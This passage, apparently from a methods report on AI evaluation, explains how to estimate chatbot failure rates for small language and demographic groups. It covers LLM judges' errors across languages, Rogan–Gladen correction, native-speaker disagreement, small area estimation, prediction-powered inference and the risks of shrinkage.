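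For three kinds of violation, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labelled posts a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly rate, relative to its usual level. The rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is evidence against relying on complaints. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

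Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which 0.5% of posts broke a rule. Using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favours high-scoring posts much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the scores became less accurate, the estimates remained unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%. Labelling errors are a bigger problem because they can bias the estimate. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate will be nearly twice the true one.

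A chatbot operator could sample conversations in the same way. The risk classifier would probably work less well in a small language, which would make that language's estimate less precise but not biased. Sample size would be a bigger problem, because a language with 0.2% of the traffic would contribute only about 100 of 50,000 conversations drawn at random each day. The operator would have to oversample that language or combine samples from several weeks.

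### Privacy and inferred traits

Pinterest can break down its results by country or by the age of a post because its logs contain this information. Breaking down results by ethnicity or disability is harder because European data protection law forbids the use of data about ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Dialect is not on the law's list of sensitive data, but a record that someone writes in African American English can reveal their ethnicity.

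Inferring these traits from text still puts users' privacy at risk. It may reveal something a person chose not to disclose or label them falsely, and the label, right or wrong, could leak or be reused for advertising or surveillance. The resulting sample may also be unrepresentative. A dialect classifier finds the people whose writing is most distinctive and misses dialect speakers who write to a chatbot in the standard language. Disability often can't be detected from text unless the user mentions it, so an inferred sample would contain too many conversations about disability and too few of disabled users' conversations about other topics.

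To protect privacy in Daepp and Slaughter's study, filters removed names and addresses, irreversible codes replaced user identities, and the researchers deleted the conversations after classifying them. They also excluded countries with fewer than 50 users. Such a minimum makes it harder to recognise individuals, but if an evaluator applied it to language groups, it would remove the smallest ones from the results.

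A safer option is to ask users to state their language, dialect or disability voluntarily and to let researchers link the answer to their conversations. The operator can then publish only group totals. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people who distrust the company are especially likely to refuse. The operator can partly check for such differences by comparing how often volunteers and other users return after their first conversation.

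## Deciding whether an answer failed

After sampling conversations, an evaluator needs people or software to judge whether each answer failed. In English, evaluators can hire as many graders as they can afford. In a small language, they may find only two or three people who read it well and know enough medicine or law to spot a wrong answer. These graders belong to the same group as the users, so they are hard to recruit for the same reasons the users are hard to sample. They may also disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should write formally or use everyday words.

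Many evaluators save on human graders by using an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades another model's answers. But a judge trained on little text in a language may misunderstand answers in that language, so it is likely to be weakest in the same languages as the system under test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched an archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 used a judge in multilingual settings or for languages with little digital text, and many of those 33 relied on a single judge model.

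### How a judge can hide a gap

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of failed answers that it marks as failures. Its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Together they determine the failure rate that a judge reports:

reported rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented example below, a system fails twice as often in a small language as in English, but the judge misses half of the failures in the small language.

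| | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Failures found, as a share of all answers | 9% | 10% |
| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 4.5% | 4% |
| Reported failure rate | 13.5% | 14% |

The true gap is 10 percentage points, but the gap measured from the judge's grades is 0.5 percentage points. Grading more answers with the same judge would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

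If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, solving the equation for the failure rate removes the error:

failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English this gives 0.085/0.85, or 10%, and for the small language 0.09/0.45, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. To measure sensitivity and specificity, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The sample must include answers the judge passed, because those include the failures it missed.

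The judge's errors need to be measured separately in each language. In the example, reusing the English figures would correct the small language's rate to 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%, a calculation that looks rigorous but still hides the gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's errors can differ even between two models answering the same questions. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models put the less accurate one ahead, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct ranking. Errors in borrowed figures matter most when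 the judge is weak, because the formula then divides them by a smaller denominator.

Separate measurements for each group are expensive because people must first identify failures. Suppose native speakers grade 200 random answers in the small language and find about 40 failures, of which the judge caught about 20. The 95% Wilson interval for the judge's sensitivity then runs from 35% to 65%. Even if the evaluator knew everything else exactly, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 15% to 30%.

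Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines all the sources of random error:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *f*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *f*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *p* is the reported rate among the *n* answers that only the judge graded, *f* is the corrected failure rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. People found *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ acceptable answers in their sample. If the judge grades 1,000 answers in each language and people grade another 200, the margin of error is about ±4.5 percentage points for English and ±10.3 for the small language. The 200 human grades alone would give ±4.2 and ±5.5, so in the small language the evaluator would do better to use only the human grades. Prediction-powered inference, another way of combining a judge's verdicts with human grades, loses less precision when the judge is weak.

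The correction is more useful when the human-graded sample is not random. For example, an evaluator could measure the judge's sensitivity more precisely by giving the graders a set of answers with many suspected failures. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on those answers as on the rest. Choosing answers because the judge flagged them would break that condition and make its sensitivity look too high.

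### How well language models grade in other languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the language of an answer. They had five models, including GPT-4o, judge correct answers to the same questions in different languages, 25 in all. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their summary gives an average of about 0.3, but their published values average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

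Kappa makes some of these judges look worse than they are. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. On average, its verdicts for any two languages could have differed on at most about 5% of questions. Kappa is low here because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when a judge accepts nearly everything. The mathematics results are more worrying, since the five judges rejected between 15% and 44% of correct solutions. But every answer in the study was correct, so it measured only false alarms, not how many failures a judge misses in each language. Missed failures were what hid the gap in the example.

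Later work suggests that judges are often too lenient in small languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared judges' scores for identical content in 23 languages and found higher scores in languages with fewer resources. If an evaluator counts every answer below a fixed score as a failure, more bad answers will pass in those languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language requires language-identification software, which often mislabels messages that mix languages. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did.

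The best result for LLM judges comes from *M-GATE* (2026), which compared the average score of three LLM judges with the average score of three people. On 100 items in low-resource languages, two measures of agreement between these averages were 0.78 and 0.80, no worse than in high-resource languages. But the LLM judges scored about 0.3 points lower than people did in the better-resourced languages and no lower in the low-resource ones, so their scores would make the low-resource languages look about 0.3 points better, relative to the others, than human scores would.

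High overall agreement can also hide a judge that misses many failures. In the invented example, the judge is right about 86% of answers in the small language but misses half the failures, because most answers are acceptable and easy to pass. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a judge and a native Swahili speaker on whether English and Swahili answers meant the same. In one disagreement, the English answer contained "they're still learning" and the Swahili one "ni utoto tu" (it is just childishness). The judge treated them as similar, but the native speaker found the Swahili harsher. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of 7,470 errors in 1,050 answers, shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Judges mostly caught explicit language mistakes and cultural inaccuracies, while people also caught errors of tone and implication that take local knowledge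 to recognize.

Judges may even prefer unnatural language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a text written by a person and the same text machine-translated into another language and back. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages, showed each pair in both orders, and counted only the cases where GPT-4o chose the same version both times. It seldom preferred the machine version in high-resource languages but did so much more often in low-resource ones. A judge might therefore accept a chatbot's Zulu answers even if they annoy users by reading like translated English.

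Using several judges solves only part of the problem. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models grade the work of coding agents on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's scores were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. In seven of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave higher scores depended on the language, so the choice of judge can determine which language appears to get worse results.

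Mahmood and colleagues correct for this by comparing the judges with each other. If a judge scores Spanish higher than its general generosity and the other judges' Spanish scores would predict, they subtract the excess. On a separate test in seven languages, this raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. But the comparison can't detect an error that all the judges share, such as scoring Swahili five points too low. Judges trained on little Swahili could well share such an error, and only human grades would reveal it.

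Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, looked instead for reversals among the systems under test. Six models wrote customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, and GPT-5-mini graded them. Chung and Freienthal report that the models' ranking by grammar was stable across languages, but that their rankings by coherence in Estonian and Hungarian were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.06). That result is hard to reconcile with the published average scores, which put the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages and imply a correlation of about 0.8. The models also wrote new conversations for each language, so a real change in quality could have changed the ranking. The study is therefore weak evidence that the judge was at fault.

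The judge's instructions also affect its scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro collected 1.07 million scores from four judges using nine kinds of prompt in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average from Aya Expanse by 0.32, for the same texts. The largest drop for any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Part of Gemma's increase may be due to its unusually low scores with the basic prompt, which included an average of only 2.29 for human-written reference answers on question answering.

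The four judges agreed moderately about which prompts produced the highest scores for translations into high-resource languages (a rank correlation of 0.46), but hardly at all for low-resource languages (0.04). Chung and Freienthal, by contrast, found that translating the instructions into Estonian changed GPT-5-mini's scores by less than 0.05. An evaluator can't assume either result will hold for a new language, and should measure the sensitivity and specificity of the exact judge and prompt that will grade the answers.

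### Automatic scores that pass failed answers

Hundreds of millions of people in India write their languages in Latin letters when they use digital services. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) tested four models on this kind of writing by having each one translate 142 English questions and answers into Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters. They scored each translation by how similar its meaning was to the English original, as measured by the model BGE-M3.

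This scoring method gives a perfect 1.00 to a model that returns the English text unchanged. Qwen3.5-35B returned English or nearly unchanged English for 16.2% of the Kannada answers and 11.3% of the Telugu ones. Its real attempts at Telugu averaged 0.67, less than it would get for returning the English. The task called for Latin letters only, but Gemini 2.5 Flash used other scripts in 16.9% of its Telugu answers. Answers with whole paragraphs in the native script still scored 0.80 to 0.84.

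Simple checks for copied English, non-Latin letters and endless repetition can find these failures. Stilted or overly formal language is harder to detect. Native speakers who rated 72 answers on a 12-point scale gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 9.30, but the two models' similarity scores were almost identical (0.790 and 0.786). A language model did not grade much better, as its scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points on average. It gave one answer 10.4 points where the native speaker gave 3.

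Only one native speaker rated each language, so we can't tell how much the ratings reflect that person's taste. Kannada answers were rated slightly higher than Telugu ones (7.11 and 6.89), but the Kannada speaker may just have been more lenient. The researchers also selected many of the 72 answers because they suspected a failure, so the ratings do not estimate how often the models fail in general. The finding about copied English is much more reliable, because one person can easily tell English from Telugu.

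### When native speakers disagree

When more than one person grades each answer, their disagreement can be measured, and it is often considerable. In Chung and Freienthal's study, three Estonian speakers rated 100 conversations, and their agreement was only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, reports higher agreement among three native speakers. It was 0.69 to 0.77 on 100 texts by a related measure, just above the usual minimum of 0.667.

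Some disagreements between graders come from mistakes. If one grader overlooks a wrong dose in a medical answer, a second can point it out and they can settle on a label. Other disagreements come from different standards. Young people in a city may find a chatbot's English loanwords normal, while older people in villages find the same answer useless. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that people have already settled their disagreements. If they haven't, the judge's sensitivity will differ depending on whether the young or the older speakers' standard is used.

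The mix of graders affects the measured failure rate. Suppose young graders mark 10% of answers as failures and older graders mark 30%, and two thirds of the graders are young because they were easier to find online. The simple average is 16.7%. If the community is half young and half older, the average should be 20%.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, correct such imbalances in classifier training data. Their method applies post-stratification weights by copying the under-represented group's labels. They tested it on 3,000 tweets with simulated graders, half of whom were more likely than the rest to call a tweet offensive. When the less sensitive half supplied two thirds of the labels, the classifier's predicted probabilities moved away from the population's views. Adding one copy of each label from the more sensitive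 half made the probabilities about as accurate as training on a balanced set of graders did, but made little difference to how well the classifier's yes-or-no decisions matched the labels. For hate speech, a rarer label, copying helped only on ambiguous tweets.

An evaluator can use the same weights to calculate a failure rate, as in the example with young and older speakers. As with any post-stratification, the weights can't supply the views of a group with no graders. Copied labels also add no information, so the margin of error has to reflect the number of people who graded.

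A single average also hides disagreement between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates a separate average for each group. A language model rates all the texts, people from each group rate some of them, and the method uses the differences between the human and model ratings to correct the model's average for each group. It also uses early results to predict where the model's errors are largest, and collects more human ratings there.

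They tested this on existing ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, using 200 human ratings in each trial. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.2's ratings alone produced intervals that contained an age group's true average in only 12% to 53% of trials. After the correction, the intervals contained it in 95% of trials. For people aged 50 and over, the error fell from more than 24 percentage points to 5.2. Choosing the 200 ratings at random gave an error of 5.6 points for the same group, so most of the improvement came from having any human ratings at all. Across the three age groups, the average error was lower with random choice (3.9 points, compared with 6.0). Directing more ratings to the hardest group is therefore worthwhile mainly if the evaluator cares more about that group than about the average.

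Asking the model to answer as a member of the group could not replace human ratings. With that prompt, the intervals for people aged 35 to 49 never contained the true average. The method therefore lets an evaluator use fewer graders from each group, but not zero. It also does not settle whose standard should define a failure. If young speakers reject 10% of a chatbot's answers and older speakers reject 30%, the evaluator should report both figures, because a developer who saw only the 20% average would not know that older speakers reject answers three times as often.

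## Estimates that borrow information from other groups

An evaluator who tests a chatbot in 40 languages may have only 20 graded answers in the language with the least data. A *direct estimate* of the failure rate, which uses outcomes from that group only, will have a very wide interval. The evaluator can narrow it by also using results from the other 39 languages. Survey statisticians call this *small area estimation* because they developed it for districts with too few respondents for a reliable direct estimate.

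### Trading variance for bias

With a random sample, a direct estimate has no bias, but in a small group its variance is large. The average over all groups has a tiny variance, but it is biased for any group that differs from the average. The typical size of an estimate's error depends on both:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

A mixture of the two figures can therefore be closer to the truth than the direct estimate. The standard way to choose the mixture is a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, set it out in two equations:

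direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = prediction from the group's characteristics + group effect

For a chatbot, the characteristics might include how much text in the language is online. A regression across all the groups supplies the prediction. The group effect is the part of the true rate that the characteristics don't explain, and its variance is the *between-group variance*. The estimate for each group is then

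estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

γ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance)

In an invented example, the chatbot fails on 6 of 20 answers in a small language. The direct estimate is 30%, with a sampling variance of 0.3 × 0.7/20 = 0.0105. The regression predicts 14%, and the between-group variance is 0.0035, so true rates typically differ from their predictions by about 6 percentage points. The weight on the direct estimate, γ, is 0.0035/(0.0035 + 0.0105) = 0.25, so the combined estimate is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 14% = 18%. This pull towards the prediction, called *shrinkage*, weakens as data accumulate. With 60 failures in 200 answers, γ is 0.77 and the estimate is 26%.

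If the model is right, the mean squared error is γ times the sampling variance. In the example, this halves the typical error from 10.2 percentage points to 5.1. The actual reduction is a little smaller because the evaluator also has to estimate the regression and the between-group variance, and those estimates are poor when there are only a few groups.

The formula also needs a sensible sampling variance. If the 20 answers contain no failures, the usual calculation gives a variance of zero, so γ is 1 and the estimate is exactly 0%. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the variance from the predicted rate or by averaging variances across groups. Calculating it from the predicted rate of 14% makes the estimate about 9%. The model also assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve, but Rao and Rao point out that this may not hold in very small samples.

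### Shared effects and interactions

Many small groups are combinations of larger ones, such as older women who speak a particular dialect. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses what the larger groups have in common to estimate performance for the small ones. The paper tests a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Dividing a sample of 5,000 admissions by race, age and sex gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than 10 observations, and only six observations came from Hispanic women over 80.

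Their regression estimates each group's rate as a baseline plus an effect for its race, an effect for its age band, an effect for its sex and effects for characteristics such as earlier hospital visits. It also includes an effect for each specific combination of race, age and sex, so it could reproduce every direct estimate exactly. To discourage that, the fitting procedure (known as the lasso) penalises large effects. It minimises

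Σ (fitted rate − direct estimate)² / sampling variance + *λ* × Σ |effect|

When *λ* is zero, the results are the direct estimates, and when it is very large, every group gets the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues chose *λ* by cross-validation, fitting the regression repeatedly with a tenth of the data left out and picking the value that best predicted the missing part.

They compared the estimates with the true rates among all 73,988 admissions in their evaluation data. The regression was much more accurate than separate direct estimates, especially for groups with at most 25 observations. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still covered the true rate close to 95% of the time. But two older shrinkage methods that use no information about the groups' characteristics were about as accurate, so most of the gain in accuracy came from shrinkage itself.

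Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed Koenecke and colleagues' speech recognition data, which covered 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. The regression lowered the highest estimated error rates, those for Black men, and raised the lowest, those for white women. Nobody knows the true rates, so the results can't show which estimates were closer to them. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, race and sex seemed to interact, meaning that their combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's error rates first, they found clear effects of race and of sex but no evidence of an interaction.

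An interaction can exist even when the data show no evidence of it, and missing it can be serious for a small group. Suppose a voice assistant fails 8% of the time for young speakers of the standard language, speaking a dialect adds 10 points, and being over 70 adds 6. The shared effects predict a failure rate of 24% for dialect speakers over 70. If the true rate is 44%, because the oldest people speak the dialect most strongly, only an effect specific to that combination can account for the other 20 points. With four such speakers in the sample, the penalty will probably remove most of that effect.

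### Combining predictions with population counts

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* uses shared effects to correct a sample's make-up. The evaluator fits a regression to individual outcomes, with effects for characteristics such as age, schooling and region, and shrinks the effects of categories with few participants. The regression then predicts a rate for every cell (every combination of characteristics), and the evaluator weights the predictions by the number of people in each cell:

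estimated failure rate = Σ (*N_c* × predicted rate in cell *c*) / Σ *N_c*

Ordinary post-stratification uses the observed rate in each cell, which is useless if a cell has only one participant. Here the regression estimates the rate in such cells using data from similar ones.

The method needs to know how many members of the target population are in every cell. Separate totals for age and region, which are enough for raking, won't do. The counts must also describe the right population. In an invented example, the regression predicts these failure rates for a dialect:

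| | Predicted failure rate | Share of dialect speakers | Share of the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Young, village | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Older, city | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| Older, village | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The estimate for dialect speakers is 24% with the right counts, but 17.6% if the evaluator uses the national counts because nobody has counted dialect speakers.

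*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the adjustment can matter. In a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their surname. Multilevel regression and poststratification, adjusting for age, education, state and decade of marriage, lowered the estimate for the United States to 29%, with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. Raking gave 26%, with a sampling error of about 2.1 points.

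However, Giordano and colleagues found a fault that the usual checks would have missed. They calculated the weights that the regression method implicitly gives each respondent. With these weights, the sample matched the population well on each characteristic, but not on the combination of education and decade of marriage. The raked sample did match on that combination, although the researchers had not set it as a target. An evaluator interested in a small group defined by a combination of characteristics should therefore check that the weighted sample matches the population on that combination.

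Like raking, the regression method assumes that participants are typical of their cell. Both methods also assume that the sample includes every kind of person in the population. The regression produces an estimate for villagers over 70 even if the study reached none, but it then assumes that age and village life have the same effects together as they do separately.

### Correcting predictions with human grades

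Information can also come from cheap predictions of individual outcomes, such as an LLM judge's verdicts. *Prediction-powered inference* averages the predictions over all *N* answers, then corrects the average with the errors found in a random sample of *n* answers that people have graded:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f_j* + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y_j* − *f_j*)

Here *f_j* is the prediction for answer *j*, and *y_j* is 1 if people found a failure and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all the answers, and the second covers only those that people graded. Suppose a judge marks 14% of all answers as failures. In the graded sample, it marks 13% and people mark 20%, so the estimate is 14% + (20% − 13%) = 21%. The correction removes the judge's systematic errors, and accurate predictions make the estimate more precise.

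A poor predictor can make it less precise. The tuned version therefore uses only part of the information in the predictions:

direct estimate + *λ* × (average prediction for all answers − average prediction for graded answers)

This *λ* is the slope from a regression of human grades on predictions, not the lasso penalty. A value of 1 gives the untuned method and 0 gives the direct estimate. Useless predictions do little harm because they give a slope near 0.

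The table shows both versions applied to the invented judge that catches 90% of failures in English but only 50% in a small language. The judge grades 1,200 answers in each language, and people grade 200 of them.

| Method | Margin of error, English | Margin of error, small language |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | ±4.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±4.5 | ±10.3 |
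| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 | ±5.2 |
| Tuned version | ±3.0 | ±4.9 |

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division that makes the sensitivity correction so imprecise when the judge is weak. But the judge still adds less precision in the small language, where it is needed most. The tuned estimate there is as precise as one from about 260 human grades alone, compared with about 370 in English.

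These formulas are older than their use in AI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that prediction-powered inference for an average is algebraically the same as the *difference estimator*, which survey statisticians described in 1976. The tuned version corresponds to the *generalised regression estimator*, also from survey statistics. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallel, but adds that most of the newer work also covers quantities other than averages and totals, such as regression coefficients. Evaluators can therefore use decades of survey research to decide, for example, how many answers to grade in each group.

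As with the sensitivity correction, each group needs its own graded answers. With only 20 human grades in the small language, the tuned estimate has a margin of about ±15 points, compared with ±17.5 for the human grades alone.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, propose a method that uses labelled data from all the groups to learn how predictions relate to true outcomes and recalibrate the predictions. It then corrects each group's remaining error with that group's own labels. For example, if a judge is too lenient in every language, pooling 20 grades from each of 40 languages can reveal this. Each language's own 20 grades are then needed only to correct the error specific to that language.

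### Smoothing the corrected estimates

Kawano and colleagues combine these ideas in a method called *prediction-powered smoothing*. They calculate a tuned estimate for each group, then apply the Fay–Herriot model to those estimates. The predictions make each group's own estimate more precise, and their average for each group also serves as a characteristic in the regression that supplies the target for shrinkage. An extended version uses a hierarchy of categories, so groups in the same category share more information.

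They tested the method on answers by Microsoft's model phi-4 to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They knew whether each answer was correct, so they could calculate the model's true accuracy on each type. They then drew 100 random samples, each containing 10% of the questions (about 27 per type), and measured how far the estimates were from the true accuracy. They used a weak predictor, which was whether an earlier model specialised in mathematics had answered the question correctly, and a strong predictor, which was the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly.

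| Method | Typical error, weak predictor | Typical error, strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Fay–Herriot without a predictor | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Smoothing with the hierarchy | 7.2 | 5.9 |

The lowest error, 5.9 points, is close to the 5.6 points that direct estimates achieved with twice as many labels. Every method's 95% intervals covered the true value 93% to 95% of the time. Untuned correction with the weak predictor was worse than ignoring the predictor.

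Pooling alone, without a predictor, reduced the error by only 0.2 points, whereas similar methods helped a great deal with the diabetes patients. Under the formula for γ, shrinkage has little effect when the differences between groups are much larger than their sampling errors. That was probably true of the tasks, because a model can be good at one type and bad at another. Nobody has shown whether language groups are more like the patients or the tasks. If failure rates range from 5% to 60% across languages, pooling without good predictors will probably help little.

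Two predictors that were similarly accurate on single questions differed in how much they improved the group estimates. A small general-purpose model's answers correlated with phi-4's about as weakly as the mathematics model's did (0.33 and 0.31). But adding the general model's average for each task type to the Fay–Herriot model cut the error to 7.2 points, while adding the mathematics model's averages cut it only to 7.8. The mathematics model was misleadingly good at mathematics and poor at following instructions. An LLM judge that is good overall but inconsistent across languages could mislead in the same way.

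Kawano and colleagues also used the rated answers in PRISM, treating them as the traffic of one service. They divided the answers into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 language models and three conversation types, and sampled 10% of the ratings. GPT-5-nano predicted all the ratings for about six dollars. Its predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings, but at 0.93 with group averages. In one sample, the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates had 95% intervals that averaged 15 points wide on the rating scale of 1 to 100. Tuned correction narrowed this average to 12 points and smoothing to 7. These groups also had the lowest satisfaction.

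Much of that gain depended on information that few chatbot operators have. Besides the judge's scores, the best method used each answer's length, whether it was the first answer in the conversation and whether the participant preferred it to an alternative. Over 100 samples, its typical error was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for direct estimates. With the judge's scores alone, smoothing had an error of 2.3 points without the hierarchy and 1.9 with it.

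The groups in both tests were task types and combinations of models and conversation types, not groups of users. The PRISM groups averaged about 108 labelled answers each, more than an evaluator may get from a small language community. The samples were also random, and the same paper's simulation of biased labelling showed that predictions don't correct for a biased sample.

### Choosing a method without knowing the truth

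In practice, evaluators don't know the true rates, so they can't tell which method came closest. Kawano and colleagues developed a score for comparing methods without them. They randomly divide the labelled answers into five parts, fit each method to four of them, and compare its estimate for each group with the direct estimate from the remaining part. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the squared differences.

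The direct estimate from a fifth of the sample is itself very inaccurate. In the PRISM test, its typical error would be about 5.8 points, so a method with a true error of 1.5 points would seem to have an error of about 6, roughly four times the true figure. An earlier correction subtracts the noise from dividing the sample into parts.

A subtler problem remains. If the whole sample happens to contain too many failures from one group, all five parts will tend to as well. A method that stays close to the direct estimate will then look good because it repeats the sample's bad luck. To remove this advantage, the new score subtracts

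*d* − 2 × covariance between the direct estimate and the method's estimate

where *d* is the variance of the direct estimate. For the direct estimate itself, the covariance equals *d*, so the correction raises its score by *d*. For a method that uses no labels, the covariance is zero and the score falls by *d*.

Over 100 PRISM samples, the new score overstated the chosen method's error by 7% on average, while the uncorrected score gave four times the true error. Holding out half the sample for checking overstated the error by a factor of 2.6. The uncorrected score was just as good for choosing a method, but the correction matters when the evaluator has to report the size of the remaining error or decide whether to collect more data.

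In PRISM, the score averages over all groups in proportion to their traffic, so a language with 0.2% of the traffic has only 0.2% of the weight. A method can get the best score and still be badly wrong about that language. Scoring the language separately would avoid this, but if it had only 20 labels, splitting them into five parts would leave four in each.

### Badly served groups pulled towards the average

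Shrinkage assumes that an unusual result is partly due to chance. This assumption is wrong for a group that really is unusually badly served, and evaluators study small groups largely to find such cases. Suppose the true failure rate in the invented small language is 40% and the evaluator finds 8 failures in 20 answers. The direct estimate happens to be exactly right, and its Wilson interval (22% to 61%) contains the true rate. With the same prediction of 14% and the same between-group variance as before, the model's estimate is 20%, half the true rate, and its narrower 95% interval, from about 10% to 30%, excludes the true rate.

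A method can perform well on average over many groups and still make large errors for a few. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) simulated a US mathematics test and estimated average scores for ethnic groups within states, where samples were often too small to publish. A standard model included one effect for each ethnic group, the same in every state, and one effect for each state. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time with the ten states most like the rest of the country, and 50% of the time with the ten most unusual states. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 students per sample, the intervals contained the true average only 2% of the time.

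This model is more rigid than Fay–Herriot because it has no separate effect for a particular ethnic group in a particular state. An evaluator would make the same mistake by assuming that a dialect raises the failure rate equally in every region. Yavuz and Kaplan's alternative lets each effect vary between states and estimates how much it varies. Its intervals had 93% coverage in both sets of states.

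In the unusual states, the flexible model was less accurate for groups with at most three students. Its average error was 22 points, compared with 8 for the standard model, on a scale where students' scores have a standard deviation of about 40. This comparison favors the standard model, because the simulation had placed the true averages of these groups close to the national average. For groups with more than 30 students, the flexible model was more accurate, with an average error of 5.2 points compared with 6.4.

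Yavuz and Kaplan then analysed the international PISA test, dividing students in 78 countries by immigration status. The gap between native students and first-generation immigrants ranged from 91 points in natives' favour to 96 points in immigrants' favour, so a single immigration effect could not fit every country. Yet the standard model's intervals were only about 6 points wide, even for groups with at most 30 students. For those groups, the flexible model's intervals averaged 79 points wide, compared with 109 for direct estimates. An ordinary model with effects that vary by country did almost as well, so the benefit did not depend on Yavuz and Kaplan's particular method.

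Better information about the groups can reduce the harm from shrinkage. If the regression predicted 35% for the small language instead of 14%, pulling the estimate towards the prediction would do little damage. Kawano and colleagues' results support this, since their biggest gains generally came from predictors of group averages. But good predictors are scarce for small languages, and LLM judges are often least reliable there. Large groups also dominate an ordinary regression because their direct estimates are precise, so English and Spanish may largely determine the prediction for Zulu. Rao and Rao describe an alternative, *observed best prediction*, which gives more weight to groups with large sampling variances. In the work they review, it could be much more accurate than the usual method when the regression was wrong, and it compared well when the regression was right and there were many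 groups.

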